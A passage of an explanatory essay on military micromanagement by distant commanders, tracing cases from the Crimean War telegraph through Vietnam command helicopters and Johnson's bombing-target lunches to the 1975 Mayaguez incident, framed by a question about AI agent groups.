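# Micromanagement by remote commanders, from Vietnam to drone video, and whether AI collectives would repeat it

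## What micromanagement is and how faster communications make it possible

Micromanagement means that a superior makes decisions that would normally belong to a subordinate. In armies, the typical complaint is that a general or minister far from the fighting tells a junior officer where to put his soldiers. For most of history this was impossible, because orders travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. The telegraph, then radio, satellite links and live drone video each shortened the delay, and soldiers and historians disagree about the effects. Some see a steady growth of interference, but Lamb (2020), in *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, argues that too little supervision by American civilian leaders since the Second World War has done far more damage than too much. The debate now extends to groups of AI agents, which exchange messages almost instantly and could in principle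 all take orders from one agent in the group.

### The chain of command

The US Defense Department defines command as the authority of one person "for the direction, coordination, and control of military forces". *Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), a study for the research institute RAND, quotes that definition and a comment that the commander answers for everything his forces do or fail to do. This authority runs along the chain of command, in which each officer takes orders from one superior and gives them to a handful of subordinates. The number of subordinates is his span of control, and each level in the chain is an echelon. The US Army's echelons look roughly like this, though sizes vary a good deal between armies and periods.

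| Echelon | Rough size | Usual commander |
|---|---|---|
| Squad | 9 soldiers | Sergeant |
| Platoon | 30 to 40 | Lieutenant |
| Company | 100 to 200 | Captain |
| Battalion | 500 to 1,000 | Lieutenant colonel |
| Brigade | 3,000 to 5,000 | Colonel |
| Division | 10,000 to 20,000 | Major general |
| Corps | Two or more divisions | Lieutenant general |
| Theatre | All forces in a region | General or admiral |

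Above the theatre commander stand the defence minister and the head of government.

Military decisions can be strategic, operational or tactical. Strategic decisions settle what a war is for and what to spend on it. Operational decisions link battles and movements into a campaign. Tactical decisions settle how to fight a particular engagement, such as where a unit moves or what it fires at. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes the traditional command structure as a pyramid, with the strategic commander at the top and the tactical commanders along the bottom.

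The word "normally" makes the definition of micromanagement hard to apply, because what is normal changes over time. In the opinion article *We Preach Subordinate Empowerment, So Why Don’t We Practice It?*, Burke (2016) complains that an American battalion commander often approves missions that he could have approved twenty years earlier as a platoon leader. If that is right, a colonel who signs off on a patrol today is following the rules, though his predecessor would have called it meddling.

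Modern Western armies have a doctrine called mission command, under which a superior tells subordinates the purpose of a task and lets them choose how to do it. The idea descends from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik* and arose partly from necessity. In the Napoleonic era, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Leadership and the Art of Restraint* points out, higher commanders had no choice but to trust the people below them. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, argue that because officers devised the method for an age of poor communications, its past success does not prove that it suits an age of good ones. They add that the lower ranks of older armies were not especially free, since a Macedonian phalanx or a Roman maniple would have fallen apart if the men inside it had made independent decisions. They also find that the American services use the term in two senses. Joint doctrine,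 which all the services share, treats mission command as one way of commanding among several, while the Army treats it as a whole philosophy of command.

Builder and his co-authors describe an extreme form of delegation, in which the commander's plan is so sound, and so well explained, that he could leave the battlefield before the fighting starts without changing the result. Each echelon, down to the squad leader, would have its own smaller plan that fits within the plan of the echelon above. During the battle, the most important messages would be reports that the plan was failing. They offer this ideal as a reference point that real commanders rarely if ever reach. In one of their cases, Field Marshal Montgomery fell short of it with Market Garden, the airborne attack in the Netherlands in 1944. He explained his plan clearly enough, but it was unsound and ignored correct intelligence, and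 his system of command could not correct the errors once the battle had begun.

### When a superior should step in

Oversight is the broader activity of watching, questioning and, when needed, correcting a subordinate's decisions. Lamb acknowledges that it sometimes involves micromanagement, but he says a superior should intervene this way only when his wider view shows him a risk to the larger enterprise that subordinates cannot see. He contrasts this with an officer who micromanages with no new information to add, overruling a junior because he remembers how he did the job himself.

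Lamb's test is weak because it relies on the superior being convinced that he sees more, and a superior with a good view of part of a battle may be convinced and wrong. It therefore helps to have a separate term, over-centralization, for moving decisions upward until results are worse than if lower levels had decided. Micromanagement can improve the result or spoil it, and a general can feel equally sure of himself in either case.

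### From the telegraph to the radio

A superior can take over a decision only if the news reaches him, he makes up his mind, and his order arrives before it is too late to act. Faster communications deliver both the news and the order sooner, so he can take over decisions that must be made more quickly.

Histories of micromanagement by remote commanders usually start with the Crimean War (1853–56), in which Britain and France fought Russia around the port of Sebastopol. The first detailed account of the battle of Balaclava took twenty days to appear in London, according to Peterson's *The Queen's Messenger*, a history drawn largely from British archives. The Foreign Office hoped that steamers and couriers could cut the delay for official messages to five or six days. In April 1855, the firm of R. S. Newall laid some 300 miles of cable under the Black Sea, after which a message between the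 Crimea and London or Paris took about five hours.

Messages that took five hours each way could be used to interfere in a siege that lasted most of a year, but they were too slow to direct a cavalry charge. The wire also stopped well short of the fighting. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Bodies on the wire*, a 24-mile field telegraph joined the British headquarters to eight stations, and beyond those, orders still travelled by horse or on foot. So the telegraph let a distant capital intervene in campaign plans, but tactical decisions stayed with commanders in the field.

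Singer's popular account goes further, claiming that generals "sipping tea back in England" realized they could send daily plans to the front, and did so. He gives no example. Hansard instead records a demand for daily reports from the front. On 26 April 1855, as the line was opening, the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told the House of Commons that he wanted the commander to send "every day some information" about events there. Many questions followed by telegraph to obtain that information. Peterson relays a report that General Simpson, who took over the British command that summer, spent up to fourteen hours a day replying to them. Simpson complained to the war minister, Lord Panmure, that a dragoon had woken him with a telegram asking about a captain's centipede bite, and that the captain turned out to have a boil. He also suspected that people were sending messages in Panmure's name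 without the minister's knowledge.

The telegram remembered as "Look after Dowb", another favourite example of London's meddling, was a minister's request for a favour for a relative. The request may deserve criticism, but it was not a tactical order. Hansard records that Palmerston read out the real sentence in March 1856, in which Panmure recommended young Dowbiggin to the general's attention "if he is fit, and you have a vacancy".

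London may still have tried to direct the campaign. Napoleon III, the French emperor, told one of his generals that the British government was urging the same strategy on its own commander. But the documented burden on the British side was mostly questions and distraction. Despite this, Admiral Lyons, who commanded the British fleet, reportedly thought the cable had shortened the war by two or three months.

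Radio reached much further down the chain of command because it needed no wire and could follow a moving unit. A voice link also let a superior ask a question and give an order within the same minute. By the Second World War, a headquarters could talk to formations, and often to small units, while they fought. The evidence for how commanders used radio is uneven. Burke says that many company commanders went on patrol with their platoons to escape their superiors' demands on the radio, and he quotes an unnamed Prussian general on the misery of having a telegraph wire attached to his back. He traces neither story to a witness or a document, so both are better read as soldiers' lore.

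Singer also gives no date or unit for his other example, that Hitler radioed highly detailed orders to individual units on the Eastern Front. A similar case is better documented. On 21 January 1945 Hitler ordered commanders down to division level to report planned attacks and withdrawals early enough for him to countermand them. A division is several echelons above a company, and the order concerned permission more than detailed instruction. Hitler was still claiming an extreme degree of control from afar, which depended on fast communications.

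A communications link makes micromanagement possible, but whether commanders use it that way depends on other factors. Burke names two: commanders now answer publicly for errors that once went unnoticed, and the Army has become less tolerant of mistakes. Subordinates also invite micromanagement, because, as Burke observes, they no longer hesitate to ask for guidance when they have an easy way to do it.

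### What a superior gains and loses by deciding

The most obvious gain is a wider view, since a headquarters may know that a second enemy force is approaching or that a truce is hours away. Hill and Niemi add that a soldier can't detect some of what matters in modern war with his own senses, such as electronic signals and attacks on computer networks, so a distant staff can know more about his situation than he does.

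Central decisions can also make a force consistent. Lamb cites the US Army's own study of brigades in Iraq, where some units found tactics that plainly worked and others went on without them. He thinks senior officers had taken the warnings against micromanagement so much to heart that they seem to have been reluctant to impose the better methods, which therefore did not spread.

Political responsibility is another reason for micromanagement. Snyder's *Command and Control*, a 1993 textbook for officers, compares the consequences of failed control at different levels. In a single engagement, troops may lose the battle or fire on their own side, while failure at the strategic level may lead to an escalation that nobody wanted. Tense international situations leave so little room for error that governments often take extraordinary measures to control events. Elected leaders have an obvious reason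 to want a say in a shot that might start a war, because they will have to answer for that war.

The person on the spot, however, has local knowledge that he cannot easily or quickly pass upward. He can see the ground, he knows which of his men are exhausted, and he may sense that a village is too quiet. Hill and Niemi set out the standard argument for delegation in these terms. Reports lose detail at each echelon on the way up, so a high headquarters must either make worse decisions with less information or delay them while it recovers the missing detail.

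Live feeds, meaning video or position data that reach a headquarters as events happen, weaken this argument but do not refute it. Hill and Niemi distinguish awareness, which is knowing what is happening, from understanding, which is knowing why it is happening and what to do about it. Technology is making awareness easier to get, but understanding is still scarce, and either a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away may have it. Hill and Niemi would give each decision to whoever can make the best choice in time to affect the outcome. High strategic risk, complex problems, serious consequences for mistakes and a small number of operations favour a higher echelon. A need for speed or adaptation, relevant detail that the links do not carry, poor communications and a large number of simultaneous operations favour a lower one. They expect autonomous weapons to shift decisions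 towards higher echelons, since a junior officer could hardly adjust a group of machines that coordinate faster than he can think.

The rule is sensible but awkward to follow, because someone has to judge who understands best, and the senior person in the conversation usually does the judging.

Micromanagement also takes superiors away from their own work. Singer observes that a captain cannot fill in for a general who is busy doing the captain's job. A superior's attention is limited however good the link, and a wide span of control stretches it further. Micromanagement changes subordinates too. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* quotes the Victorian diplomat Sir Horace Rumbold, who complained of the "telegraphic demoralisation" of men who had once acted for themselves and were now "content to be at the end of the wire". Rumbold was hardly neutral, since he was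 defending his own profession's independence, but his worry is reasonable because people who never make decisions get no practice at it.

### Four questions for every case

Stories about meddling generals usually stop at the meddling. To find out whether it did harm, one has to ask more:

1. What did the link carry?
2. What did the senior person decide?
3. What did he know that the person on the spot did not, and the reverse?
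4. What would probably have happened otherwise?

The last question is the hardest to answer because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the Crimean War, something close to that alternative did happen.

On 3 May 1855 French and British troops sailed for Kertch, a port on the Russian army's main supply route. That night the French commander, General Canrobert, received a short telegram that Napoleon III had sent from Paris the day before. In it the emperor made the operational decision to attack the Russian army in the field, and told Canrobert to begin as soon as reinforcements arrived from Constantinople. Canrobert himself concluded that he had to call back the French ships, and he sent a fast steamer after them. The whole force was ashore again by 6 May.

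Napoleon had a view of the whole war and a serious argument. Sebastopol was not surrounded, and defeating the army outside would have cut it off. But he almost certainly did not know that the ships were leaving, while Canrobert knew both that and how angry his British allies would be.

The telegram delayed the expedition by about three weeks and helped bring about Canrobert's resignation within a fortnight. His successor, General Pélissier, sent the expedition out again on 22 May. The false start had warned the Russians, but some 15,000 allied infantry still met almost no resistance, and the allies destroyed ships and stores all around the Sea of Azov. The first attempt would very probably have succeeded too.

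Pélissier received orders over the same telegraph line. In early June the emperor explicitly ordered him to surround Sebastopol before pressing the siege any further. Pélissier went ahead with the assault he had already planned, and on 7 June the allies captured the outworks in front of the city. His next big attack, on 18 June, failed with heavy losses. The allies had still not surrounded Sebastopol when the Russians gave up its southern side in September.

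## Vietnam: commanders in helicopters and bombing targets chosen in Washington

In the Crimea, General Pélissier could go ahead with his own assault because the emperor, who disagreed with him, was in Paris. An American captain in Vietnam had less freedom, since his superior might be circling overhead and talking to him by radio.

In 1965 the United States sent large ground forces to South Vietnam to defend its government against the Viet Cong, the South's communist insurgents, and the North Vietnamese army. It also began a long bombing campaign against the North that year. Both efforts led to famous complaints of micromanagement. Soldiers on the ground blamed colonels and generals who hovered over small fights in helicopters, while officers in the air war blamed President Lyndon Johnson, who picked bombing targets at the White House.

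### The command helicopter

The command helicopter began as an improvisation. In the early 1960s South Vietnamese commanders and their American advisers faced hit-and-run attacks at scattered points in the jungle, and they wanted to get there quickly while staying in radio contact with the troops, aircraft and artillery. Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned military history site, describes an early attempt in which crews lashed three radios together in the cabin and fixed the antennas to the landing skids. In early 1963 an Army team in South Vietnam drew up requirements for a proper radio console, and the first ones arrived that December. With its map board and operations table, each console took up so much room that crews had to remove the door gunners' seats, and the extra weight upset the helicopter's balance. The console worked well without the board and table, and in July 1964 the American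 headquarters in Saigon urgently asked for a helicopter command post for every South Vietnamese division.

According to Hay's *Tactical and Materiel Innovations* (1974), the console that the Army approved in 1965 had five radios on different frequencies. One could carry orders to the ground units while another reached the air controllers who were directing bombers, and a long-range set could call the corps headquarters for more air support. In an American helicopter, the passengers were usually the commander of the force, his operations officer, an artillery officer, and an air support officer. The head of the helicopter unit or his deputy often flew. Sometimes a commander from the next echelon up came too, or sent a staff member.

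A man in that seat could therefore hear far more of the battle than anyone below him, but his view was more limited. He had only his own eyes, without the live video that headquarters would watch in Afghanistan in 2002, and trees covered much of Vietnam. Marshall and Hackworth's *Vietnam Primer*, which drew on group interviews with about a hundred rifle companies, warned that a village could look unguarded and unfortified from 100 feet directly overhead and still hide a formidable position. Infantry on the ground had the same trouble. Graham (1984), who served as a sergeant in the Central Highlands, recalls in *Vietnam* that his unit almost never saw the enemy, even in a firefight.

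Graham also gives an example of local knowledge. His platoon was supposed to have more than thirty men in three squads, but it never reached that number and ran on two squads. He suspected that even his battalion commander did not know this. His superiors once gave the platoon ten minutes' notice of a mail delivery by helicopter, too little time for 22 men to secure the landing site. The flight gave away their position, and they walked into an ambush afterwards.

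Hay thought the practice was worth its drawbacks. He believed a commander could not control units spread widely through jungle from a traditional command post on the ground. From the air, the commander could move troops and coordinate artillery, attack helicopters and bombers while talking to the units they were supporting. Aircraft also relayed radio messages between units too far apart to reach each other directly. Hay quotes a signals officer who thought the 1st Cavalry Division's evacuation of wounded men would have suffered badly without these relay aircraft.

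Hay acknowledges several drawbacks of commanding from a helicopter. Bad weather forced the helicopter down to heights where ground fire could reach it, and the weight of the radios reduced the fuel it could carry. A single crash could also kill the commander and most of the people who might replace him. Hay had led a division in Vietnam, so he saw the practice from the top, and his list leaves out what captains complained about most, which was being micromanaged by the commanders overhead.

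### How many commanders were overhead?

The best-known description of the abuse is in the military historian Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985). He imagines a company commander in a firefight while his battalion, brigade and division commanders circle overhead, each above the last. The general in charge of the corps area may also turn up. Each wants the captain to switch to his frequency and explain what is happening. Like General Simpson's complaint about the telegraph, van Creveld's is largely about questions, because briefing four superiors in turn leaves the captain little time for his company.

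Van Creveld describes a general scene rather than a particular battle, which leaves open how often such scenes occurred. Official studies support him in general terms. *A Study of Strategic Lessons Learned in Vietnam* (1980), which BDM Corporation wrote for the Army, concluded that radios and helicopters had given commanders the opportunity to intrude on subordinate units "to a degree never before experienced". It does not count how often commanders used that opportunity.

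The nearest thing to a survey is *Maneuver Company Commanders and Their Battalion Commanders in Vietnam* (Corcoran, 1989). Corcoran, a lieutenant colonel at the Army War College, reviewed interviews with 72 officers who had led companies in combat. Of the 65 who discussed their battalion commander's leadership, 39 (60 per cent) condemned it and 26 supported it. The 60 per cent figure doesn't measure micromanagement from helicopters, because hovering was only one of the 39 officers' complaints. They also objected to pressure to inflate the count of enemy dead, to undeserved medals, and to starched uniforms in the jungle.

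Some of the interviews do describe commanders micromanaging from helicopters. One officer remembered "squad leaders in helicopters above us" and the frustration of having a senior officer break into his radio traffic during a firefight. Another blamed the "1,500 foot mentality" of his superiors. In the paper's most blatant case, a battalion commander tried to run a squad's ambush by radio from his operations centre rather than a helicopter, telling the squad leader to hold his fire until the commander gave the order.

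Other officers complained that they hardly ever saw their commander. One officer's commander visited only by helicopter, and only when it was very safe. Both complaints could apply to the same commander, because a colonel who stays in the air can interrupt his captains all day without learning what conditions are like on the ground. As a young officer, Corcoran admired a battalion commander, whom he calls Colonel Max, who was always overhead during fights, asking for reports and arranging fire support. After one battle, the colonel landed and took out a badly wounded soldier instead of waiting for a medical helicopter. Corcoran's admiration ended months later, when the colonel came back and asked him to sign a recommendation for a Silver Star for that day. Corcoran then realized that in nine months no one from his battalion or brigade headquarters had spent a night in the field with his men.

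The officers in these interviews had all stayed in the Army and done well enough to reach its staff colleges, and they spoke ten to eighteen years after the events. Corcoran thinks those who left might have been harsher. The studies and interviews make it very likely that interference from the air was familiar to officers, but they do not show that commanders from three or four echelons were regularly over one company at the same time.

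### An ambush on the Rach Ba Rai

Few accounts follow a commander flying overhead minute by minute. *Seven Firefights in Vietnam* (Albright, Cash and Sandstrum, 1970), an official Army history based on unit records and interviews, includes one such account.

In September 1967 Colonel Bert David, whose brigade travelled on Navy boats, planned to trap a Viet Cong force at a bend in the Rach Ba Rai, a narrow river in the Mekong Delta. One battalion would land north of the bend and another south of it, while a third came overland from the east. To reach its beaches, the northern battalion had to sail past the suspected enemy position. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Mercer Doty, flew above the convoy with an artillery officer, and his staff followed in a command boat. Lieutenant Commander F. E. Rhodes of the Navy commanded the boats from the water.

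At 7.30 on the morning of 15 September, rockets and machine-gun fire hit the convoy from both banks. The ambush ran for 1,500 metres along a channel about thirty metres wide, and most of the enemy positions were within five metres of the water. Rockets struck both minesweepers, several gunboats and the command boat, where a blast knocked Rhodes unconscious for a few seconds.

Doty first felt a wry satisfaction that the enemy was where he had expected. He thought it more important than ever to get past and land. From the air he could see the whole channel, full of weaving boats, and could tell the battalion behind had no room to come through. Then he saw one troop carrier break out of the ambush and head for the beach, and he told his operations officer to send in the rest. The carrier put Captain Wilbert Davis ashore with a single platoon.

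Rhodes came to the opposite conclusion. At 7.50 he ordered every boat to turn back because the fire was too heavy, he needed fresh crews, and the damage to the minesweepers had left the convoy exposed to mines. Navy procedure also required minesweepers to go ahead of troop carriers. Doty had been urging the rest of the lead company forward, and despite his radios and his view of the river, he learned of the order only twelve minutes later, at 8.02. He had to call Davis back. Davis's boat ran the ambush again alone, and a rocket killed one sailor and wounded four.

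The second attempt began just after ten. Rhodes now had two fresh minesweepers, another gunboat and replacement crewmen. Doty had arranged artillery fire along both banks just ahead of the boats, and he also had gunships and jets. The Viet Cong still fired all along the line. One rocket killed a soldier and wounded eighteen others, leaving five men of a platoon fit to fight ashore. The convoy still got through.

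On land, the helicopter was useful. The scrub was so thick that three companies within 150 metres of each other took an hour to meet. Doty helped them link up from above and directed artillery and air strikes. But he knew less about conditions on the ground. When the captain of the company that had suffered most doubted that it could carry out its mission, Doty told him he had little choice, and the company went on. By evening the battalion had moved only about 500 metres. David ordered it to halt for the night, accepting that the enemy might slip away, and many did. In the whole operation, the Americans lost 7 dead and 123 wounded and found 79 enemy bodies.

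Little of this was micromanagement, since Doty was mostly making his own battalion's decisions from a helicopter. But the day shows how far a good view could mislead a commander. Doty could see that a boat might get through, while Rhodes knew the state of his crews and minesweepers. If Doty had commanded the boats too, he would very probably have pressed on at 7.50. Davis's escape suggests that some of the others would have got through. But the second run brought serious losses even with fresh minesweepers and much heavier fire support, and the first would have continued without either.

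### A commander who landed with his troops

Lieutenant Colonel Harold Moore commanded from the ground at Ia Drang, the first big battle between American troops and North Vietnamese regulars. On 14 November 1965 he landed with his leading company at a clearing called X-Ray, near the Cambodian border. Within an hour his men caught a North Vietnamese deserter. Moore went to the spot with an interpreter and learned that three enemy battalions were on the mountain above the clearing.

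The fighting began early in the afternoon. Moore placed the companies himself as they arrived, and he gambled by putting one on the southern side, which left his rear open. That company soon held off a strong attack from the south-west. When fire swept the clearing, he told eight incoming helicopters not to land. Later he let two companies stop trying to reach a cut-off platoon, after one captain reported that his men had gained only 150 metres and that all his platoon leaders were dead or wounded.

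Moore still had a command helicopter, but he put his operations officer, Captain Gregory Dillon, in it. Dillon circled above with the artillery and air officers, relayed requests for fire and kept the brigade informed. Smoke, dust and a lack of landmarks still made the first artillery fire ineffective, so Moore told the artillery officer to start the shelling on the mountain and walk it down towards the clearing. Rescuers could not pinpoint the cut-off platoon. It survived that day largely because a sergeant in the platoon, Clyde Savage, took over a radio and brought shells down within twenty metres of his own men. The view from the air was more useful after dark, when Dillon noticed lights moving on the mountain and reported them as targets.

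Colonel Thomas Brown, the brigade commander, was also in the air that afternoon. He arrived overhead by 2.30, saw shells landing halfway up the mountain, and radioed Moore to bring them closer. Brown had an excellent view, but he was correcting a tactical decision without knowing that Moore had told the gunners to fire at those distant targets whenever they had no urgent mission close in. The intervention seems to have done no harm. The story is more credible because its author, John Cash, served on Brown's staff during the battle.

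Brown's other decisions were appropriate for his level of command, and they helped. He sent Moore another company when Moore asked for one. He also ordered a second battalion to approach on foot the next morning, because he thought the enemy would expect a stream of helicopters.

Two battles are limited evidence, and the conditions differed, since Moore could walk around his clearing while Doty's men were strung out along a river. Still, Moore's arrangement kept the coordination in the air and the main decisions on the ground, where he could question a prisoner and watch the fire sweeping the landing zone. However, he could see only one part of the valley and might easily have been killed.

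### Picking targets at lunch

President Johnson controlled the bombing of the North from much further away. The campaign, called Rolling Thunder, ran from March 1965 until the autumn of 1968. Its purpose was to raise the pressure on North Vietnam gradually until its leaders stopped supporting the war in the South.

*The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy* (Clodfelter, 2015) describes how Johnson went over the targets and chose them after lunch on Tuesdays with his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, his national security adviser and his press secretary. Lawyers who were friends of the president often joined them. No military officer attended regularly until October 1967, more than two and a half years into the campaign, when Johnson invited General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Joint Chiefs are the heads of the armed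 services and the president's senior military advisers.

Washington sent out approved targets in packages that covered one week at first and later two. By law, orders went from the president through the defence secretary to the theatre commander, but BDM Corporation explains that the secretary normally passed them through the Joint Chiefs. For the bombing of the North, the theatre commander was Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp in Hawaii, who sent the orders on to the Air Force and Navy. General William Westmoreland, who ran the ground war from Saigon, was not the main channel for them.

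Johnson also restricted where aircraft could fly. They needed his personal approval to enter the airspace over Hanoi, the capital, or Haiphong, the main port, and had to keep a set distance from the Chinese border. An air commander would normally choose which bridge or depot to hit, so Johnson's control was micromanagement, whatever its merits.

### Fast links or fear of a wider war

By the 1960s an American president could speak to almost any headquarters in the world within moments. BDM Corporation attributes presidents' tight personal control of sensitive operations to this capability and to the constant fear of a third world war. For Rolling Thunder, the fear seems to have been much more important.

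A target list that changes every week or two does not need an instant link, and even the telegraph of the Crimean War could have carried it.

The ground war is even better evidence, because Johnson had the same links to it and used them differently. Until the crisis of early 1968, he largely left the fighting in the South to the military. Leslie Gelb, who directed the secret government history known as the Pentagon Papers, thought Johnson did so partly to make up for his tight control of the air war. Air strikes in the South needed approval only from the South Vietnamese official in charge of the province. During the crisis, when the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese attacked cities across the South and surrounded the Marine base at Khe Sanh, General Wheeler telephoned Westmoreland at least once a day for several weeks. BDM Corporation calls this "inter-continental hand-holding" and thinks it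 distracted Westmoreland.

The difference was that a raid near Hanoi could bring China or the Soviet Union into the war, and one in the South could not. As a senator during the Korean War, Johnson had watched American leaders misjudge China, whose armies attacked when American troops advanced towards its frontier. Clodfelter adds that Johnson feared losing support for his social programmes at home and making the United States look like a bully abroad. A pilot or an admiral could not supply any of this information. Looking back in 1976, General Donald Bennett thought war had become too costly to let a tactical commander with a limited grasp of the strategic problems make all the decisions.

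Fast links still affected reporting and the chain of command. BDM Corporation judged that headquarters in Hawaii and Washington demanded excessively detailed reports from the field, and the messages handled by Sharp's headquarters rose from 29,000 a month in 1964 to 60,000 in 1967. Junior and senior staff officers also telephoned across the Pacific to get round the formal chain of command. This sometimes saved valuable time, but BDM Corporation found many of the calls frivolous or lazy.

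The military also centralized control from a distance. In December 1972, under President Richard Nixon, B-52 bombers attacked North Vietnam for eleven days. The staff of Strategic Air Command in Omaha, Nebraska, set their routes, altitudes and tactics. The senior air commander in Saigon had no part in the planning, though he had to support the raids from day to day. The bombers repeatedly flew the same predictable patterns. Critics blamed this for unnecessary losses, and some crews came close to mutiny before the planners changed their methods. This is a better example of over-centralization than Johnson's lunches, because a distant staff made tactical decisions that crews over the target could see were going wrong. BDM Corporation attributes the arrangement to political sensitivity, a preference for secrecy, and Strategic Air Command's refusal to hand over its bombers.

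### Did Johnson's control spoil the bombing?

Many senior officers thought gradual escalation had made the air war less effective. Admiral Sharp held that air power could have achieved its aims only if used dramatically and forcefully, and that escalating gradually wasted the opportunity. He also faulted the Joint Chiefs for not taking their objections to the president more often, as the law allowed. BDM Corporation agrees with the critics of gradual escalation in the executive summary of its study, describing the air war as a mixture of gradual steps and "signals" to the enemy, all of which proved counterproductive.

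Clodfelter agrees that Johnson's restrictions made the campaign very hard to carry out, but he doubts that lifting them would have won it. From 1965 to 1968, the enemy in the South fought on average only one day a month. In August 1967, some 300,000 Viet Cong and North Vietnamese troops needed just 34 tons of supplies a day from outside South Vietnam, less than one per cent of what the North imported. No bombing campaign could have stopped such a small flow of supplies. Johnson eventually approved much bigger targets. American aircraft destroyed much of the North's oil storage in 1966 and attacked its power stations, its only steel mill and its only cement factory in 1967, but the war went on as before.

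The armed services also hampered their own bombing campaign. In 1966 they divided North Vietnam into seven bombing zones, four for the Navy and three for the Air Force, and each service rarely let the other into its zones. They then competed to fly the most missions. During a bomb shortage that year, pilots took off with partial loads to keep the mission count up, and one Navy pilot was ordered to attack a major bridge with only his cannon. Johnson's lunches didn't cause these problems, which came, if anything, from too little central control.

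Critics of Johnson can point to 1972, when Nixon bombed the North much more heavily and with better results. Clodfelter replies that the war had changed by then. North Vietnam had invaded the South with tanks, heavy guns and more than 100,000 troops, and an army like that needs fuel and ammunition, which bombers can cut off. Nixon had also improved relations with China and the Soviet Union enough to bomb as he saw fit.

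Clodfelter has the stronger argument about supplies. The effect on North Vietnam's will to fight is harder to judge. A massive attack in 1965 might conceivably have shaken its leaders, but it was also the attack most likely to bring China into the war. Johnson's caution reduced that risk somewhat, even if it badly hampered the air commanders.

While the president was studying individual targets in the North, hardly anyone in Washington was examining the plan for the ground war, where most American deaths occurred. General Bruce Palmer noticed a "curious lack of any real debate" about it until very late. BDM Corporation found that the Joint Chiefs and the defence secretary rubber-stamped the annual campaign plans from Saigon until 1969. This fits Lamb's view that accounts of civilian interference in Vietnam exaggerate it. In 1966 a study for the Army's chief of staff questioned Westmoreland's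 strategy of wearing the enemy down and recommended giving priority to securing the villages. At the request of Westmoreland's headquarters, the Army downgraded the study to a "conceptual document", and for a time Army officers could not discuss the study's existence outside the Defense Department.

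## The Mayaguez incident, 1975

In 1975, seven years after President Johnson's bombing campaign ended, communist forces in Cambodia seized an American merchant ship, the SS *Mayaguez*, and its crew of 39. During the operation to recover them, President Gerald Ford decided what to do about a single fishing boat while American jets circled it, whereas Johnson had chosen bombing targets days before the aircraft took off. All the sailors came home unharmed, but 41 American servicemen died in the operation.

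Ralph Wetterhahn, a former Air Force pilot, wrote in *The Last Battle* that the fighting was "micromanaged from no less than the office of the President". Lamb rejects that view in his 2018 book, *The Mayaguez Crisis, Mission Command, and Civil-Military Relations*, which draws on interviews, memoirs and declassified messages. A reviewer for HistoryNet calls Lamb's book the definitive account.

### The first two days

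On 12 May 1975 Cambodian gunmen in small boats captured the *Mayaguez* in the Gulf of Thailand. South Vietnam had fallen twelve days earlier, and Cambodia's new rulers, the Khmer Rouge, had held its capital for less than a month. A company in Indonesia picked up the ship's distress call, and the American defence attaché in Jakarta passed it to Washington.

Ford heard the news at his morning briefing, when it was already evening in Cambodia, eleven hours ahead. Around noon he met the National Security Council (NSC), his senior foreign policy, defence and intelligence advisers. The United States had no diplomatic relations with the Khmer Rouge, so it tried to reach them through China. Within about twelve hours of the distress call, American patrol aircraft were watching the ship.

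Pilots near the ship could radio an airborne command post, which relayed messages to Lieutenant General John Burns's headquarters at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Burns answered to Pacific Command in Hawaii. Reports went from there to the Pentagon and then to the White House. An order could come back while the same aircraft were still overhead.

The people at the top of the chain of command did not trust each other. Henry Kissinger was secretary of state and also headed the NSC staff. According to *Lessons Learned From 1975 Mayaguez Incident*, the Department of War's account of a talk by Lamb, Kissinger's staff doubted that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would carry out the president's orders. Lamb said the Mayaguez incident was the only crisis or war that a president had managed directly and solely through the NSC.

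On 13 May the Cambodians moved the ship to Koh Tang, a small island about thirty miles from the mainland. Ford's advisers met again that morning in Washington and heard that an aircrew had seen what looked like some of the ship's crew going ashore there. Ford then told the military to intercept any vessel approaching or leaving the island.

Meanwhile, the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* and the destroyer *Harold E. Holt* sailed towards Koh Tang, and Marines flew from Okinawa and the Philippines to Utapao, the nearest Thai air base. Burns's headquarters planned to act sooner by landing Air Force security policemen on top of the ship's cargo containers. One of the helicopters carrying them to Utapao crashed, killing all 23 men aboard, more than half of the Americans who died in the operation. The military then dropped the plan.

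### The fishing boat

On the morning of 14 May, a fishing boat left Koh Tang for the mainland port of Kompong Som. The crew of the *Mayaguez* was aboard, but nobody in the American chain of command knew that. As Ford's advisers gathered for a third meeting, late in the evening in Washington, the decision about the boat developed in this way:

1. The pilots had orders to sink any such boat that would not turn round.
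2. They flew close enough to see what Hughes (2016), in *Abandon Ship*, reports as "Caucasian faces" on board, and held their fire.
3. They tried warning shots and then tear gas, but the boat kept going.
4. The question of whether to sink it went up the chain to Washington.
5. Ford let the boat go on into Cambodian waters, and it reached the mainland.

Sinking the boat might kill the sailors, but letting it go might give the Khmer Rouge hostages in a port where the CIA estimated they had 2,000 troops. The pilot had seen the faces on board and could judge the first risk better than anyone in Washington, while Ford could better judge the second. He and his advisers remembered the *Pueblo*, a Navy ship that North Korea had captured in 1968, holding its crew for eleven months.

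Hughes credits Ford with sparing the boat, while Lamb gives much of the credit to Schlesinger and his officials, who feared that crew members might be on the Cambodian boats and refused to issue orders to fire on all of them. Lamb told his Pentagon audience that, in hindsight, Schlesinger's actions had saved the crew's lives. The two accounts are compatible, because the pilots' hesitation and the Pentagon's reluctance kept the boat afloat long enough for Ford to make an exception to his own policy.

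This was clearly micromanagement, since whether an aircraft fires on a boat is about as tactical as a decision can be. It turned out well, but the link to Washington mainly helped to correct a danger that Washington had created. A blanket order to sink boats made sense only if the crew stayed where they were, and the men who gave it could not see who was in each boat. Without a link, the pilot would have had to choose between disobeying the order and probably killing the people he was there to save. He might well have spared the boat anyway, since he had already held his fire.

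### Why the crew's departure did not change the plan

If the crew had gone to Kompong Som, as the pilots' report suggested, there was no point in looking for them on Koh Tang. David Mets, who flew a C-130 transport in the operation, later said that he "knew, or thought I knew" early on 14 May, Washington time, that the crew was not on the island. He added that this was less clear in Washington.

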